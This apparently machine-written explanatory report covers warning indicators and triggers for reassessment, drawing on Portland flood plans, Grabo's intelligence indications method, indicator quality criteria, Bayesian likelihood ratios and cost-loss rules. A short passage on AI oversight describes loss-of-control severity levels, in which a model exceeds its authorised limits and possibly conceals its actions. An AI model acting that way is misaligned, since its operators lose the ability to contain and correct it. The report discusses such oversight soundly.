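# Warning indicators that trigger reassessment in disaster planning, disease surveillance and AI oversight

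## What is a warning indicator, and what does it mean to trigger a reassessment?

A warning indicator is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that suggests a feared event has become more likely. Flood agencies, volcano observatories and health authorities keep sets of these signs, each with a level at which staff must review a plan or carry it out. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to do the same. River flooding is the easiest example for learning the terms, because the warning depends mostly on one number, the height of the water.

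Four drainage districts in Portland, Oregon, share a flood system, with 27 miles of levee, that protects 12,745 acres of low ground from the Columbia River. Multnomah County Drainage District's *Flood Emergency Action Plan* (2016) bases staff duties on the river level at one gauge, in Vancouver on the opposite bank. Staff do their ordinary work when the level is below 15 feet and no high water is forecast, and they take on more duties as the river rises.

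| Water at the Vancouver gauge | Duties |
|---|---|
| Forecast to reach 15 ft | Inspect the flood system; reread the reports of the 1996 flood and the past year's levee inspections; map the weak places |
| 15 ft | Patrol the levees weekly; report to partner agencies every 24 hours |
| 17.2 ft and still rising | Patrol daily |
| Forecast to reach 21.5 ft | Patrol round the clock |
| 21.8 ft | Open a command post; review the evacuation plans |
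| Forecast to reach 23 ft | Close the gaps in a floodwall; begin the first mandatory evacuations |
| 29.7 ft | Evacuate the two westernmost districts |

When the forecast reaches 15 feet, the district must review its position. Operations staff record the state of the system, and the incident commander, who runs the response, rereads the reports from 1996, the last large flood there, to identify risks that need immediate work. A forecast of 23 feet requires a different response. Closing the floodwall shuts a main road, and the City of Portland starts evacuating businesses with hazardous materials, residents who need extra help, and occupants of properties affected by the closure.

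### Indicators, thresholds and triggers

The indicator here is high water at the gauge. It remains an indicator even in a dry August, because the district has already chosen to watch for it. An *indication* is an actual observation that the indicator has occurred, such as a reading of 15.2 feet one morning in May. People can take their time debating indicators, but an indication arrives on a particular day and may be wrong. The Institute of Medicine's *Indicators and Triggers* (2013), a disaster guide for hospitals and emergency services, therefore calls for at least a minimal check of the data before any action, however certain the data seem.

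A *threshold* is the level of an indicator at which a stated consequence follows. A *trigger* is a rule that ties one or more thresholds to a required response. The two often coincide, but a threshold can exist without a trigger. The official flood stage at Vancouver is 16 feet, and the National Weather Service's *Definitions and General Terminology* (2019) defines flood stage as the height at which rising water begins to affect lives, property or commerce. When the river passes 16 feet, the consequence is a new official category, but no trigger requires the Portland staff to change what they were doing at 15 feet.

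Some triggers need more than one threshold. The Viet Nam Red Cross prepares for a heat wave in Hanoi when forecasters expect both the temperature to exceed 37 °C and the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, to exceed a set level for at least two days in a row. Anticipation Hub's *Developing triggers for forecast-based financing* describes this rule and others that release aid money before a disaster strikes.

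Thresholds are set for particular decisions, so they can differ between communities on the same river. Scappoose Drainage Improvement Company's *Flood Emergency Response Plan* (2024) uses the same Vancouver gauge to protect about 5,700 acres downstream of Portland. The company's manager reviews emergency procedures at 16 feet, close to Portland's figure. Evacuation is considered only at 28 feet, five feet above the forecast level that starts the first evacuations in Portland. The evacuation thresholds differ because of what lies behind each levee and what each district must do to defend it. Portland's first evacuations are partly due to the floodwall closure.

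Agencies usually group their triggers into *escalation levels*, which are ordered alert states, each with its own duties. Portland has four: standard operations, enhanced operations, partial emergency activation and full emergency activation. People can't reliably tell from a level's name what they must do. The California Nevada River Forecast Center announced that from autumn 2024 it would rename its "monitor" stage "action/monitor" to match national usage.

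A plan with a series of warning levels also needs rules for moving back down. Sonoma County's *Russian River Flood Plan* (2023) reproduces an ordinance that closes the river, which is north of San Francisco, to boats when the water reaches 32 feet at the town of Guerneville and keeps it closed until the water falls to 25 feet. If the county used 32 feet for both closing and reopening, the river could close and reopen several times in a day when the water hovered near that level.

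### Lead time, and signs that come too late

*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. The response takes up part of that time, and in practice the remainder is what matters. Sonoma County's planners assume at least 24 hours' notice before the Russian River reaches flood stage, and they require the county to open its emergency operations centre at least 12 hours before it does. That leaves officials about 12 hours to read the forecast, decide and call in staff.

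A *leading* indicator changes before the feared event, early enough for someone to respond. A *lagging* indicator changes with the event or after it. Which label fits depends on the event. High water at the gauge leads the overtopping of a levee but lags the rain and snowmelt that caused it. Lagging indicators are still useful. For example, the last entries in the Portland plan apply when a district is already under water, and they require staff to pull out their crews and reinforce the barriers that protect the neighbouring basin.

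Mixing observed and forecast indicators can trigger actions in an odd order. In Portland, the evacuation plans are reviewed when the river reaches an observed height of 21.8 feet, but a forecast of 23 feet is enough to start the first mandatory evacuations. If the river rose fast, that forecast could arrive while the gauge still read 20 feet, and the city would begin evacuating people before anyone was required to review the plans.

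### Hits, misses and false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a town keeps records for 100 winters. It issues a warning in any winter when the forecast passes a chosen threshold, and in spring it notes whether a flood came.

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 8 hits | 16 false alarms |
| **No warning** | 2 misses | 74 correct silences |

A *false alarm* is a warning that no event follows, and a *miss* is an event that no warning preceded. The *base rate* is how often the event happens in a given period, before anyone considers a sign. Here it is 10 floods in 100 winters. Two in three of the town's warnings were false, but the town had warning of eight floods in ten. Neither figure alone is enough to judge the system. The share of winters in which the town was right is not enough either, since a town that never issued a warning would be right in 90 winters out of 100.

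If the town raises its threshold, it might then have 5 hits, 5 misses, 3 false alarms and 87 correct silences. That is 13 fewer false alarms than before, but 3 more floods without a warning. The forecasts are no better, and the town would need a better indicator to reduce both kinds of error at once.

Filling in such a table is hard for two reasons. The first is that somebody has to define the event. At Guerneville the Russian River exceeded flood stage in 35 of 64 years, according to Sonoma County, but local people treat water below 34 feet as a routine inconvenience. The river passed 42 feet, the level that threatens important bridges and roads, only four times between 1984 and 2019. In a year when the river crests at 33 feet, a warning is a hit if "flood" means flood stage, but a false alarm if it means water high enough to threaten the roads.

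The other difficulty is that the response can change the outcome. If crews raise a levee after a warning and the town stays dry, the agency may wrongly record the warning as a false alarm. The Institute of Medicine separates predictive indicators, which an agency can monitor but not influence, from actionable ones, which it can influence. The height of the Columbia is a predictive indicator for the Portland districts because they do not control the dams upstream. The districts could avoid most of this problem by scoring their warnings against the river's height rather than the damage. When an agency can change what it measures, its record of false alarms is less reliable.

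### Reassessing and acting

A *reassessment* is a required fresh look at the risk and the plan, which may or may not lead to action. Its main advantage is that it takes little work. If each of the town's 16 false alarms leads three officials to spend two days with maps and inspection records, the reviews will take 96 working days in a century, and some will find a blocked culvert that needed clearing anyway. If each false alarm empties 2,000 homes, residents will probably stop obeying evacuation orders long before the century is over. So a town can reasonably set a low trigger for review, accepting many false alarms in order to miss few floods, and still keep a high trigger for evacuation.

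Working plans set a lower threshold for review than for action. In Portland, the forecast water level that starts a review is eight feet below the level that starts the first mandatory evacuations. The National Weather Service issues flood warnings and advisories, which call for action, when its confidence in the event exceeds 80 per cent. A flood watch requires less confidence. Sonoma County describes it as a threat of flooding within the next 48 hours that is neither certain nor imminent.

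Combining the two kinds of trigger gives planners more time to prepare. In Hanoi, the Red Cross checks its forecasts six days before a possible heat wave and starts preparing if they pass both thresholds. Three days later it checks again and either goes ahead or cancels. The Anticipation Hub reports that Kenya's flood protocol works similarly, with a trigger seven days ahead and a three-day forecast that can stop the process. Early forecasts are less reliable than later ones, but a mistake at that stage wastes only some preparation.

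The Institute of Medicine makes a related distinction between scripted triggers, which front-line staff act on at once from a checklist, and non-scripted triggers, which require analysis first. It compares two tornadoes from one storm system in 2011. The tornado in Joplin, Missouri, rightly set off disaster responses immediately. After the one in Minneapolis, no hospital or ambulance service activated its disaster plan, because early reports showed mostly minor injuries that ordinary services could handle. An automatic rule would have been quicker than analysis in Joplin but wasteful in Minneapolis. Analysis avoids that waste, but it causes some delay and depends on people to do it.

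That dependence is the weak point of any trigger to reassess. Anyone can see whether a neighbourhood has emptied, but outsiders can't easily tell a review that never happened from one that found nothing wrong. For non-scripted triggers, the Institute of Medicine advises planners to settle in advance who receives the information, who analyses it and who decides. Portland's review meets much of this standard. The plan assigns most of the tasks to a particular post, and the review produces a map of the weak places and a one-page summary of past inspections, though the plan doesn't say who should write the summary.

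Other plans are looser. Sonoma County's plan lists opening a field command post among its actions for a minor flood, but according to a checklist at the back, the post ordinarily stays closed for floods of that size. An official could claim to have followed the plan either way. At Scappoose, the entry for 28 feet requires only that someone consider evacuation. That step takes little effort and can be required early, but here it is required at a height where, according to the same entry, the levee may overtop in places. In the January 2026 version, the appendix for the sheriff's evacuation plan contains a note that the plan has yet to be added.

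In the extreme case, no one has a duty to act on a warning sign. On 4 July 2025 the Guadalupe River in Texas rose more than 25 feet in 45 minutes in some areas, and the flood disaster killed at least 139 people. ASFPM (2026), the American association of floodplain managers, reports in a guide for campgrounds that no meaningful emergency action plan was in place that night. A plan might not have saved everyone, because a river rising that fast leaves very little lead time, but it also leaves no time to work out who should do what.

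### Three terms from AI

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A model can stop being one without losing any abilities, because developers have built stronger models.

A *capability evaluation* tests what an AI model can do. The evaluations in this report usually test for something dangerous, such as the ability to break into a computer network. Testers give the model a series of tasks and record how many it completes. The result serves the same purpose as a reading from a river gauge. Unlike the gauge, which runs continuously, an evaluation produces a result only when someone decides to run it.

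A *safety framework* is an AI company's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. It corresponds to the Portland table in that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place. The company usually also measures the model's capabilities and judges whether they have reached the threshold.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) presents five severity levels for loss of control, in which a model departs from its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent or contain the result. The levels are meant to show policymakers when to "pause, take stock" and intervene, so they are partly triggers for reassessment. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation, which is much harder to observe than the height of a river. Officials would have to judge this by analysis,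 possibly while the system was concealing its actions, and they don't have a century of past cases in which to count hits and false alarms.

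## How do analysts decide which signs are worth watching?

Military analysts have to choose among hundreds of possible signs of a surprise attack, most of which have innocent explanations. No single number measures how close a government is to attacking, and governments that plan a surprise attack hide what they can. A drainage district, by contrast, can rely on one gauge because nobody is trying to hide the height of the river.

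Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, wrote the first textbook on the problem, *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972). It traces US work on indications to about 1948, when the Berlin blockade led the intelligence agencies to start collecting scattered hints of Soviet plans in one place. The handbook was secret, but a condensed public edition, Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise*, appeared in 2002. The Institute for Security and Technology has since borrowed that edition's method for AI.

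### Working back from an attack

Analysts start from the event they fear and ask what the adversary must do before it. Any government going to war has to supply its forces, move them or at least alert them, and give the order. It will probably also prepare its own public. These indicators come from logic and history and apply to any country. A country's military doctrine suggests more specific ones, since officers tend to do what their schools taught them. Grabo especially valued evidence of how a country behaved in its last crisis, preferably one that ended in fighting, because otherwise nobody can be sure which moves were real preparations for war. American analysts refined their lists of Soviet indicators after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

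The analysts then break each broad heading into observable steps. "Mobilization of manpower", for example, might become a dozen entries. Even a major war involves only a small part of the resulting long list, and collectors can expect to see only some of those steps. Grabo kept hard-to-detect signs on the list in case a source happened to report one.

Early lists also sorted signs by how long before an attack they should appear, but this proved unreliable. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, and one regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May and then had it taken back. In Hungary in 1956, Soviet forces made all their preparations in a few days. Unlike a rising river, an army doesn't go through its stages in a fixed order or at a predictable speed, so even a genuine sign can be of little use for estimating when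 an attack will come.

Grabo recommended logging indications in a chronology. The analyst records each odd event in a line or two, under the date it happened rather than the date the report arrived, and notes how far to trust it. The chronology includes rumours and any moves by the analyst's own side that may have provoked a reaction. Reports arrive late and out of order, so arranging events by date may show that some that seemed unrelated began in the same week. If a change in propaganda coincides with the first secret call-up of reservists, the leadership probably made a decision shortly before both.

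Grabo had little faith in counting signs. "The mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning," she wrote. A real war produces only a fraction of the listed signs, so a low total proves little. A high total can also mislead, because some signs matter much more than others. Grabo wanted analysts to ask how rare each sign is and how often it has appeared in crises that ended peacefully. Armies hold exercises all the time but almost never give field commanders authority over nuclear weapons unless they expect to fight, so that one step should outweigh many routine ones.

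### Capabilities and intentions

Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should estimate what an enemy can do and leave aside what he intends. Commanders have good reason to follow it. In November 1950, American and allied forces in Korea advanced towards the Chinese border, assuming that China did not intend to intervene. They had prepared no defence in case it did, and the Chinese offensive brought them close to disaster.

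Grabo accepted the rule for commanders but thought it inadequate for national warning, because political leaders want to know what is going to happen. She also doubted that capabilities are easy to assess. American analysts overestimated Soviet missile forces in the 1950s, and China probably had at least twice as many troops in Manchuria in late 1950 as most estimates gave.

Grabo inferred intentions from capabilities. Threatening speeches are easy to make, so hostile governments make them constantly and an analyst learns little from one more. Calling up half a million reservists is expensive and disruptive, and a government that only wants to bluff has easier ways to do it. Grabo therefore thought an extraordinary military build-up was often the best single sign of intent. She answered sceptics with the example of spring 1944, when she thought the German high command could reasonably infer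 from the Allied armies in Britain that an invasion across the Channel was planned.

A build-up still needs a motive. Grabo suggested five questions:

- Is the leadership committed to the goal?
- Could force achieve it, at least in part?
- Are the necessary forces in place or on the way?
- Have the other options run out?
- Is the risk tolerable?

Firm yeses to all five questions make an attack likely, and each no makes it less likely. All five answers were yes for the Soviet Union in August 1968. Egypt in 1973 is a harder case. Israeli analysts believed that Egypt could not win a war, and they were largely right, though they were wrong to think its army could not cross the Suez Canal. But President Sadat didn't need to win, because he had calculated that even a military failure would bring the political result he wanted. The questions also fail when leaders miscalculate, as Grabo believed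 the Soviet leadership did when it sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

### What makes a good indicator

Later trainers turned this kind of advice into checklists. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides, requires an indicator to be observable and collectable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Its list of signs of an illegal drug laboratory helps show what these criteria mean in practice. The signs include blacked-out windows, high electricity bills and exhaust fans running in cold weather.

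A sign is observable if somebody could see it, and collectable if the information can reach the analyst. If the police suspect a house contains a drug laboratory, a neighbour can see a fan, but the police may need legal permission to read the electricity bill. A valid sign is relevant to the event, so high bills count only if drug laboratories use a lot of power. A reliable sign is one that two observers would record in the same way. Words such as "nervous" and "abnormal" are unreliable until someone defines them. A stable sign keeps its meaning over time, which is hard to guarantee when people are trying to avoid detection. Pherson Associates warns that targets learn the indicators and adapt.

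Uniqueness is the hardest quality to find in a single sign, because the sign can have other causes. Fans running in winter, for example, could belong to a restaurant. The slides therefore define an indicator as a set of conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together without the event. In one of their examples, a fall in reports of gang violence is a sign that a single gang controls a district. Good policing could cause the same fall, but it would not explain why all the shopkeepers were paying protection money to one gang.

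Proactive Worldwide (2019), a business-intelligence consultancy, teaches a five-point scale for rating diagnostic value, as part of a procedure it credits to a manual by Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson.

| Rank | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The sign fits several possible futures |
| 2 | It suggests one future but leaves the others open |
| 3 | It points to one future but needs other signs to confirm it |
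| 4 | It points strongly to one future and needs little or no confirmation |
| 5 | It fits only one future |

The consultancy also rates signs by how easy they are to obtain and how early they appear, giving the top score for more than six months' notice. These qualities often conflict. One of its sample indicators scores five for diagnostic value and five for timeliness but only one for observability, meaning that it would give clear, early warning but is very hard to obtain. Grabo thought the only completely unambiguous sign of an attack was immediate access to the enemy's decision or order, which few spies obtain.

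The ranks only put signs in order, so an analyst can't add them up to work out whether three signs of rank 3 are worth more than one of rank 4, or how worried to be after seeing all four.

### Diagnostic value as a number

Analysts compare how often a sign appears before an event with how often it appears when no event follows. The first frequency divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. For example, a hypothetical town with 100 winters of flood records issued warnings before 8 of its 10 floods and in 16 of its 90 winters without a flood. The frequencies are 80 per cent and about 18 per cent, so the ratio is 4.5. Even an alarming sign is useless for prediction if its ratio is 1, because it appears just as often when no event is coming.

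Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, shows how to combine such ratios with the base rate:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each sign

Odds are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. The town's prior odds of a flood are 10 to 90, or 1/9. Multiplying by 4.5 gives odds of 1/2, which is a probability of one in three. This matches the records, in which 8 of the 24 warnings preceded a flood.

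Suppose the chance of an attack across a border in the next six months is 2 per cent, and analysts have good figures for three signs.

| Sign | Appears if an attack is coming | Appears if not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-up of reservists | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Army takeover of civilian trains | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Issue of live ammunition | 50% | 10% | 5 |

The prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1/49. If all three signs appear and each is independent evidence, the ratios multiply to 60 and the posterior odds are 60/49. The probability is 60/109, or about 55 per cent. Three fairly strong signs raise the estimate to only slightly better than even because the event was so unlikely to begin with. From a prior of 20 per cent, the same signs would give 94 per cent. Analysts who agree on the evidence can therefore still disagree about the danger if they start from different priors. Whether 55 per cent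 justifies action depends on how damaging a false alarm would be.

Grabo describes two attempts to apply Bayes' theorem to past crises. For Korea, it gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of major Chinese intervention by mid-November 1950, about ten days before the main offensive. She guessed that the best-informed warning analysts would have said 5 to 1. For Cuba, the odds were more than 3 to 1 against strategic missiles in mid-September 1962 and even by about 7 October, roughly a week before American intelligence found the missiles. The evidence from those three weeks therefore had a combined likelihood ratio of a little over 3.

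These results are encouraging, but the people who produced them knew how each crisis had ended. Grabo warned that such studies tend to leave out the false and irrelevant reports that analysts faced at the time. She also noted that an analyst who dislikes the final figure can adjust the ratios until the figure feels right. She liked the procedure mainly because it makes people examine each piece of evidence against each hypothesis, and she thought it hardly mattered whether the answer was 65 or 75 per cent.

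### Signs that repeat each other

Analysts can multiply the ratios only if they calculate each one given the signs already seen. In the example, the army may be taking over trains mostly to carry the reservists it has just called up. After a call-up, the army might take over trains in 66 per cent of cases when an attack is coming and in 55 per cent when it is only holding an exercise. The ratio for the trains is then 1.2 instead of 3, so the product falls from 60 to 24, the odds to 24/49, and the probability to about 33 per cent. The analyst who arrived at 55 per cent had counted much of the same evidence twice, even though every report was true.

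Treating related signs as independent causes a larger error when the list is longer. Ten independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 1,024 and raise a 2 per cent risk to 95 per cent. If all ten are aspects of one mobilisation, and nine of them add nothing to the first, the correct figure is about 4 per cent. Splitting a heading into a dozen observable steps helps collectors know what to look for, but it also produces lists of related signs. Repeated reporting makes the error worse, because many of the situation reports that arrive during a crisis restate raw data from 48 hours earlier.

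Pherson Associates tells analysts to check their lists for redundant indicators. A simple precaution is to group signs that share a cause and give the group one ratio. Related signs are still worth collecting because they protect against bad reports. If the only evidence that an army has called up reservists is one doubtful source, a sighting of trains full of reservists makes the call-up much more credible, though it adds little evidence about why the army ordered it.

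### Signs that fail to appear

The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. Live ammunition appears before 50 per cent of attacks and in 10 per cent of other cases, so it is missing before 50 per cent of attacks and in 90 per cent of other cases. Dividing 50 by 90 gives a ratio of 0.56 for its absence. After analysts account for the call-up, the trains and the overlap between them, they put the risk of attack at about 9 per cent. If observers then check the front-line units and find no live ammunition, the risk drops to 5 per cent.

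The absence of a sign is much more reassuring when the sign is a step that an army can hardly skip. Suppose that field hospitals open before 95 per cent of attacks and in 19 per cent of other cases. Their presence is then 5 times as likely before an attack as otherwise, the same ratio as for the ammunition. Their absence is only 0.06 times as likely, so it would cut the 9 per cent risk to 0.6 per cent, well below where it started. Signs that seldom appear in peacetime are good for raising an alarm, but analysts need signs that almost always come before the event to call one off.

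This reasoning assumes that somebody was in a position to see the sign. If observers would notice ammunition being issued only one time in five, hearing nothing lowers the risk from 9 per cent to about 8. Grabo insisted on separating true negatives from a lack of information, and she disliked the phrase "we have no evidence that" when analysts had little chance of getting the evidence. A field report of "troop movements, negative" means little unless the reader knows which places the observer visited.

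Two of Grabo's cases show when the absence of a sign is informative. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, American officials worried that Romania would be next, although there was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on its border. Grabo thought the alarm unjustified, because analysts had seen the massive build-up before the earlier invasion. In 1962, however, the Soviet Union prepared thousands of troops and whole missile regiments for Cuba without a rumour of it reaching the West from Soviet territory, so analysts could not infer anything from the lack of reports from inside the country.

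Reassuring reports can seem more reliable than they are. Grabo estimated that things are pretty normal about 95 per cent of the time, so an agency that reported "situation normal" every day with no current information would usually be right. Signs also do not necessarily increase as an attack approaches. Grabo found that in many cases there were fewer indications shortly before an attack, and even an apparent lull.

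### Do structured lists beat expert judgement?

Intelligence agencies class indicator lists among their "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures meant to counter bias and make reasoning visible. Artner, Girven and Bruce describe the dispute over these techniques in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Critics say that the techniques take too long, displace expert intuition and can't account for all the variables in a complex problem. Supporters reply that unaided experts settle on the first plausible explanation and then read new evidence as confirming it.

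Grabo's experience partly backs the supporters' view. She recalled that "old China hands" most strongly resisted the idea of Chinese intervention in Korea, and that Soviet specialists were the least willing to believe in missiles in Cuba. But she was recalling cases from a single career, and she also thought that a warning analyst's independent view was often more accurate than a consensus.

Few experiments have tested structured methods of analysis, and their results are mixed. In 2000 Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, tested military analysts on two scenarios, with and without a structured way of comparing hypotheses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) records his conclusion that intelligence work would benefit from more structure. Artner and colleagues report, however, that accuracy improved markedly in one of his tests and hardly at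 all in the other. They also cite a 2004 Mitre Corporation experiment in which a similar technique reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional intelligence background. In two experiments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock described in 2005, writing out scenarios made predictions less accurate, though agencies use scenarios to widen the range of possibilities they consider, not to forecast.

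Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested accuracy more directly in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*. Fifty British intelligence analysts judged which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues with their frequencies. One group had just trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique in which analysts rate every clue against every hypothesis in a grid. The others used whatever method they liked. The trained group was better at telling which clues were useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

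The technique's scoring rule may be partly to blame, because it adds up only the evidence against each hypothesis. If four clues strongly support a hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it, it ranks below one with almost no support and one mild contradiction. A likelihood ratio would use the evidence on both sides. Mandel and colleagues got a far larger improvement by adjusting each analyst's probabilities afterwards, so that those for the four tribes added up to 100 per cent, and then averaging across analysts. This reduced the average error by 61 per cent.

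None of these experiments tested whether people with an indicator list give earlier or more accurate warnings than equally expert people without one, which is what a warning agency most needs to know. When Artner and colleagues interviewed US intelligence staff in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its analysis. Their own small review found that reports using the techniques covered a broader range of outcomes, which helps avoid surprise but does not show that the reports were more accurate. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, still found little agreement among US intelligence agencies on how to define warning, and without an agreed definition nobody can score hits and misses consistently.

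The case for lists of warning signs therefore rests mostly on logic. They make analysts decide in advance what would change their minds, and they show where information is missing. Correcting and averaging several analysts' estimates has stronger experimental support, but it comes from a single study in which 50 people made estimates about a fictional prisoner.

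## Where should the threshold be set?

Lowering a warning threshold catches more events but causes more false alarms. The hypothetical town with 10 floods in 100 winters could have chosen any of these settings:

| Threshold | Floods with a warning | False alarms | Hit rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0% | 0% |
| High | 5 | 3 | 50% | 3% |
| Middle | 8 | 16 | 80% | 18% |
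| Low | 9 | 36 | 90% | 40% |
| Always warn | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% |

The *hit rate* is the share of floods that were preceded by a warning. The *false-positive rate* is the share of flood-free winters in which the town issued a warning. This is easily confused with the *false alarm ratio*, the share of warnings that were false. At the middle threshold, the false-positive rate is 18 per cent but the false alarm ratio is 67 per cent, because flood-free winters are nine times as common as floods.

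A *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. The town's curve starts in the bottom left corner, where it never warns. The curve climbs steeply to the high threshold, because the town can catch half the floods from the clearest forecasts with only three false alarms. It then flattens, because catching each further flood brings more false alarms, and ends in the top right corner, where the town warns every winter. If the town tossed a coin instead of reading forecasts, its results would fall on the diagonal between those corners. Changing the threshold only moves the town along its curve, so it needs a better indicator to bend the curve towards the top left. Health agencies face the same trade-off when they set statistical alarms for outbreaks.

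### The cost-loss rule

To choose a point on the curve, the town has to know what its errors cost. Meteorologists have used a simple model for this since the early twentieth century. Taking precautions costs C whether or not the event happens, while taking none costs L only if it does.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives a rule from this by considering only the occasions on which the event has a particular probability, q. Acting costs C every time. Not acting costs L in a share q of the cases, or qL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when C is less than qL:

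act when q > C / L

For example, if a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, advise taking it whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10 per cent. Just above that probability, almost nine in ten precautions will be unnecessary, but the user will still save money on average.

The rule assumes that acting averts the whole loss. If $1,000 worth of sandbags would prevent $10,000 of flood damage, the town should lay them whenever the probability of a flood is above 10 per cent. If the sandbags would prevent only $4,000 of that damage, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. L should therefore be the loss the action avoids, which is often much smaller than the loss the event causes.

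In the town's records, moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 16 warnings, 3 of which come before floods. That is about 19 per cent, so the change is worthwhile if precautions cost less than 19 per cent of the loss from a flood. Moving to the low threshold adds another 21 warnings but catches only one more flood, so it is worthwhile only if precautions cost less than 5 per cent of the loss. Suppose precautions cost 1 unit and a flood costs 10. Over the century, precautions and flood losses would total 58 units with the high threshold, 44 with the middle one and 55 with the low one. The total would be 100 if the town either never took precautions or always did.

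Real cost-loss ratios seem to be low, though few studies have measured them. Richardson cites estimates of 2 to 5 per cent for orchard owners, 3 per cent for drying raisins and 12.5 per cent for gritting winter roads. People in these trades should therefore accept many false alarms. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the same reasoning to the body's defences. Coughing and vomiting do little harm compared with what they can prevent, so a well-regulated body will often cough or vomit when it doesn't need to. Nesse adds that better information allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety.

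Because these ratios differ, no single threshold suits every user of a forecast. Richardson examined a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead. Users with a ratio of about 30 per cent got up to 40 per cent of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but users below 20 per cent or above 60 per cent got none. A forecast that states a probability helps many more people, since each can choose the probability at which to act. Escalation levels similarly let one organisation respond at more than one threshold.

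The cost-loss rule also works only if the probabilities match how often the event happens. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, tested a machine-learning forecast on past data from Whakaari, a volcano in New Zealand. A threshold near 0.9 would have saved the most money, even though they treated a false alarm as far cheaper than a deadly eruption. The model produces scores between 0 and 1, which someone has to compare with past eruptions before treating them as probabilities. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90 per cent chance of eruption, the result would contradict the rule.

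### A rare event

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in any month. Its warning system catches 90 per cent of leaks and has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Most of the warnings will be false, even though these figures sound good. In 2,000 months the plant can expect 20 leaks, 18 of them with a warning, and 99 false alarms in the other 1,980 months. Only 18 of the 117 warnings, or about 15 per cent, come before a leak.

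A leak costs 50 units, so the expected loss after a warning is about 7.7 units. Shutting the plant for the month would prevent the leak but cost 20 units. Under the rule, a shutdown requires a leak probability of 20/50, or 40 per cent. The probability after a warning is only about 15 per cent, so a shutdown is not yet justified. A reassessment, in which engineers go through the sensor data and inspect the valves, costs 1 unit. Its threshold is therefore 1/50, or 2 per cent, so the warning is enough to justify it.

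That comparison only shows that the reassessment is worth considering, because looking at the valves doesn't stop a leak. The engineers are buying information, and the information is valuable only if it could change what the plant does next. Suppose their review confirms the danger in 15 of the 18 real cases and, wrongly, in 11 of the 99 false ones. The plant then has these options for the 117 warnings:

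| Response to each warning | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 900 |
| Shut down every time | 2,340 |
| Review, and shut down if the review confirms the danger | 787 |
| Review, but never shut down | 1,017 |

When the review confirms the danger, the chance of a leak rises to 15 in 26, or 58 per cent, which is enough to justify closing the plant. When it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. The saving comes entirely from the 26 confirmed cases. If a shutdown cost 30 units instead of 20, closing the plant would require a 60 per cent chance of a leak, so even a confirmed warning would not be enough. The review would then never change the decision, and the plant would waste one unit on each review.

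The value of any review also has a limit. A perfect one would let the plant pay 20 units instead of 50 whenever a leak was coming. After a warning, that saves 30 units in 15 per cent of cases, or about 4.6 units on average. In an ordinary month, before any warning, the same review would save only 0.3 units on average, which is less than it costs. The warning is therefore useful even though it is usually false, because it identifies the months in which a review is worth its cost.

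These calculations apply only if the engineers finish their review before the leak starts. If the review takes too long, the plant loses the chance to shut down beforehand, so it may be better to take a cheaper precaution immediately.

### Matching actions to forecasts

Aid agencies have turned the cost-loss rule into a procedure for spending money before a disaster. In *Forecast-based financing*, Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015) start with a list of possible actions and remove any that can't be finished within the lead time. For each forecast probability that could be the trigger, they count past hits and false alarms and keep the actions that would have cost less than doing nothing. Drought and famine programmes also use such triggers.

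Their calculation adds an extra cost for acting in vain, such as returning supplies to a warehouse or losing the public's trust. If that extra cost is D, their condition works out as follows:

share of actions followed by the event > (C + D) / (L + D)

If an action costs 1 unit and avoids a loss of 10, the required share is 10 per cent when false alarms cause no further damage (D = 0). It rises to 25 per cent if each false alarm causes 2 units of further damage (D = 2).

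The condition tests whether a trigger is better than no trigger, and a trigger can pass without being the best one. The town's low threshold passes at a cost-loss ratio of 10 per cent, because 20 per cent of its warnings come before floods. But the middle threshold is cheaper. The low threshold gives 21 more warnings and catches only one more flood, which its 20 per cent average doesn't show.

Emergency responders can want far fewer false alarms than a comparison of costs and losses would justify. In a trial of extreme rainfall alerts in England and Wales, flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories in the areas studied, or 25 per cent. At that rate, any action that cost less than a quarter of the loss it avoided would be justified, provided that acting on a false alarm did no further damage. But responders said that "awareness raising" was the only feasible response unless at least 70 per cent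 of alerts were correct. Of those who received the alerts, 86 per cent called them useful, but only 59 per cent reported doing anything because of an advisory.

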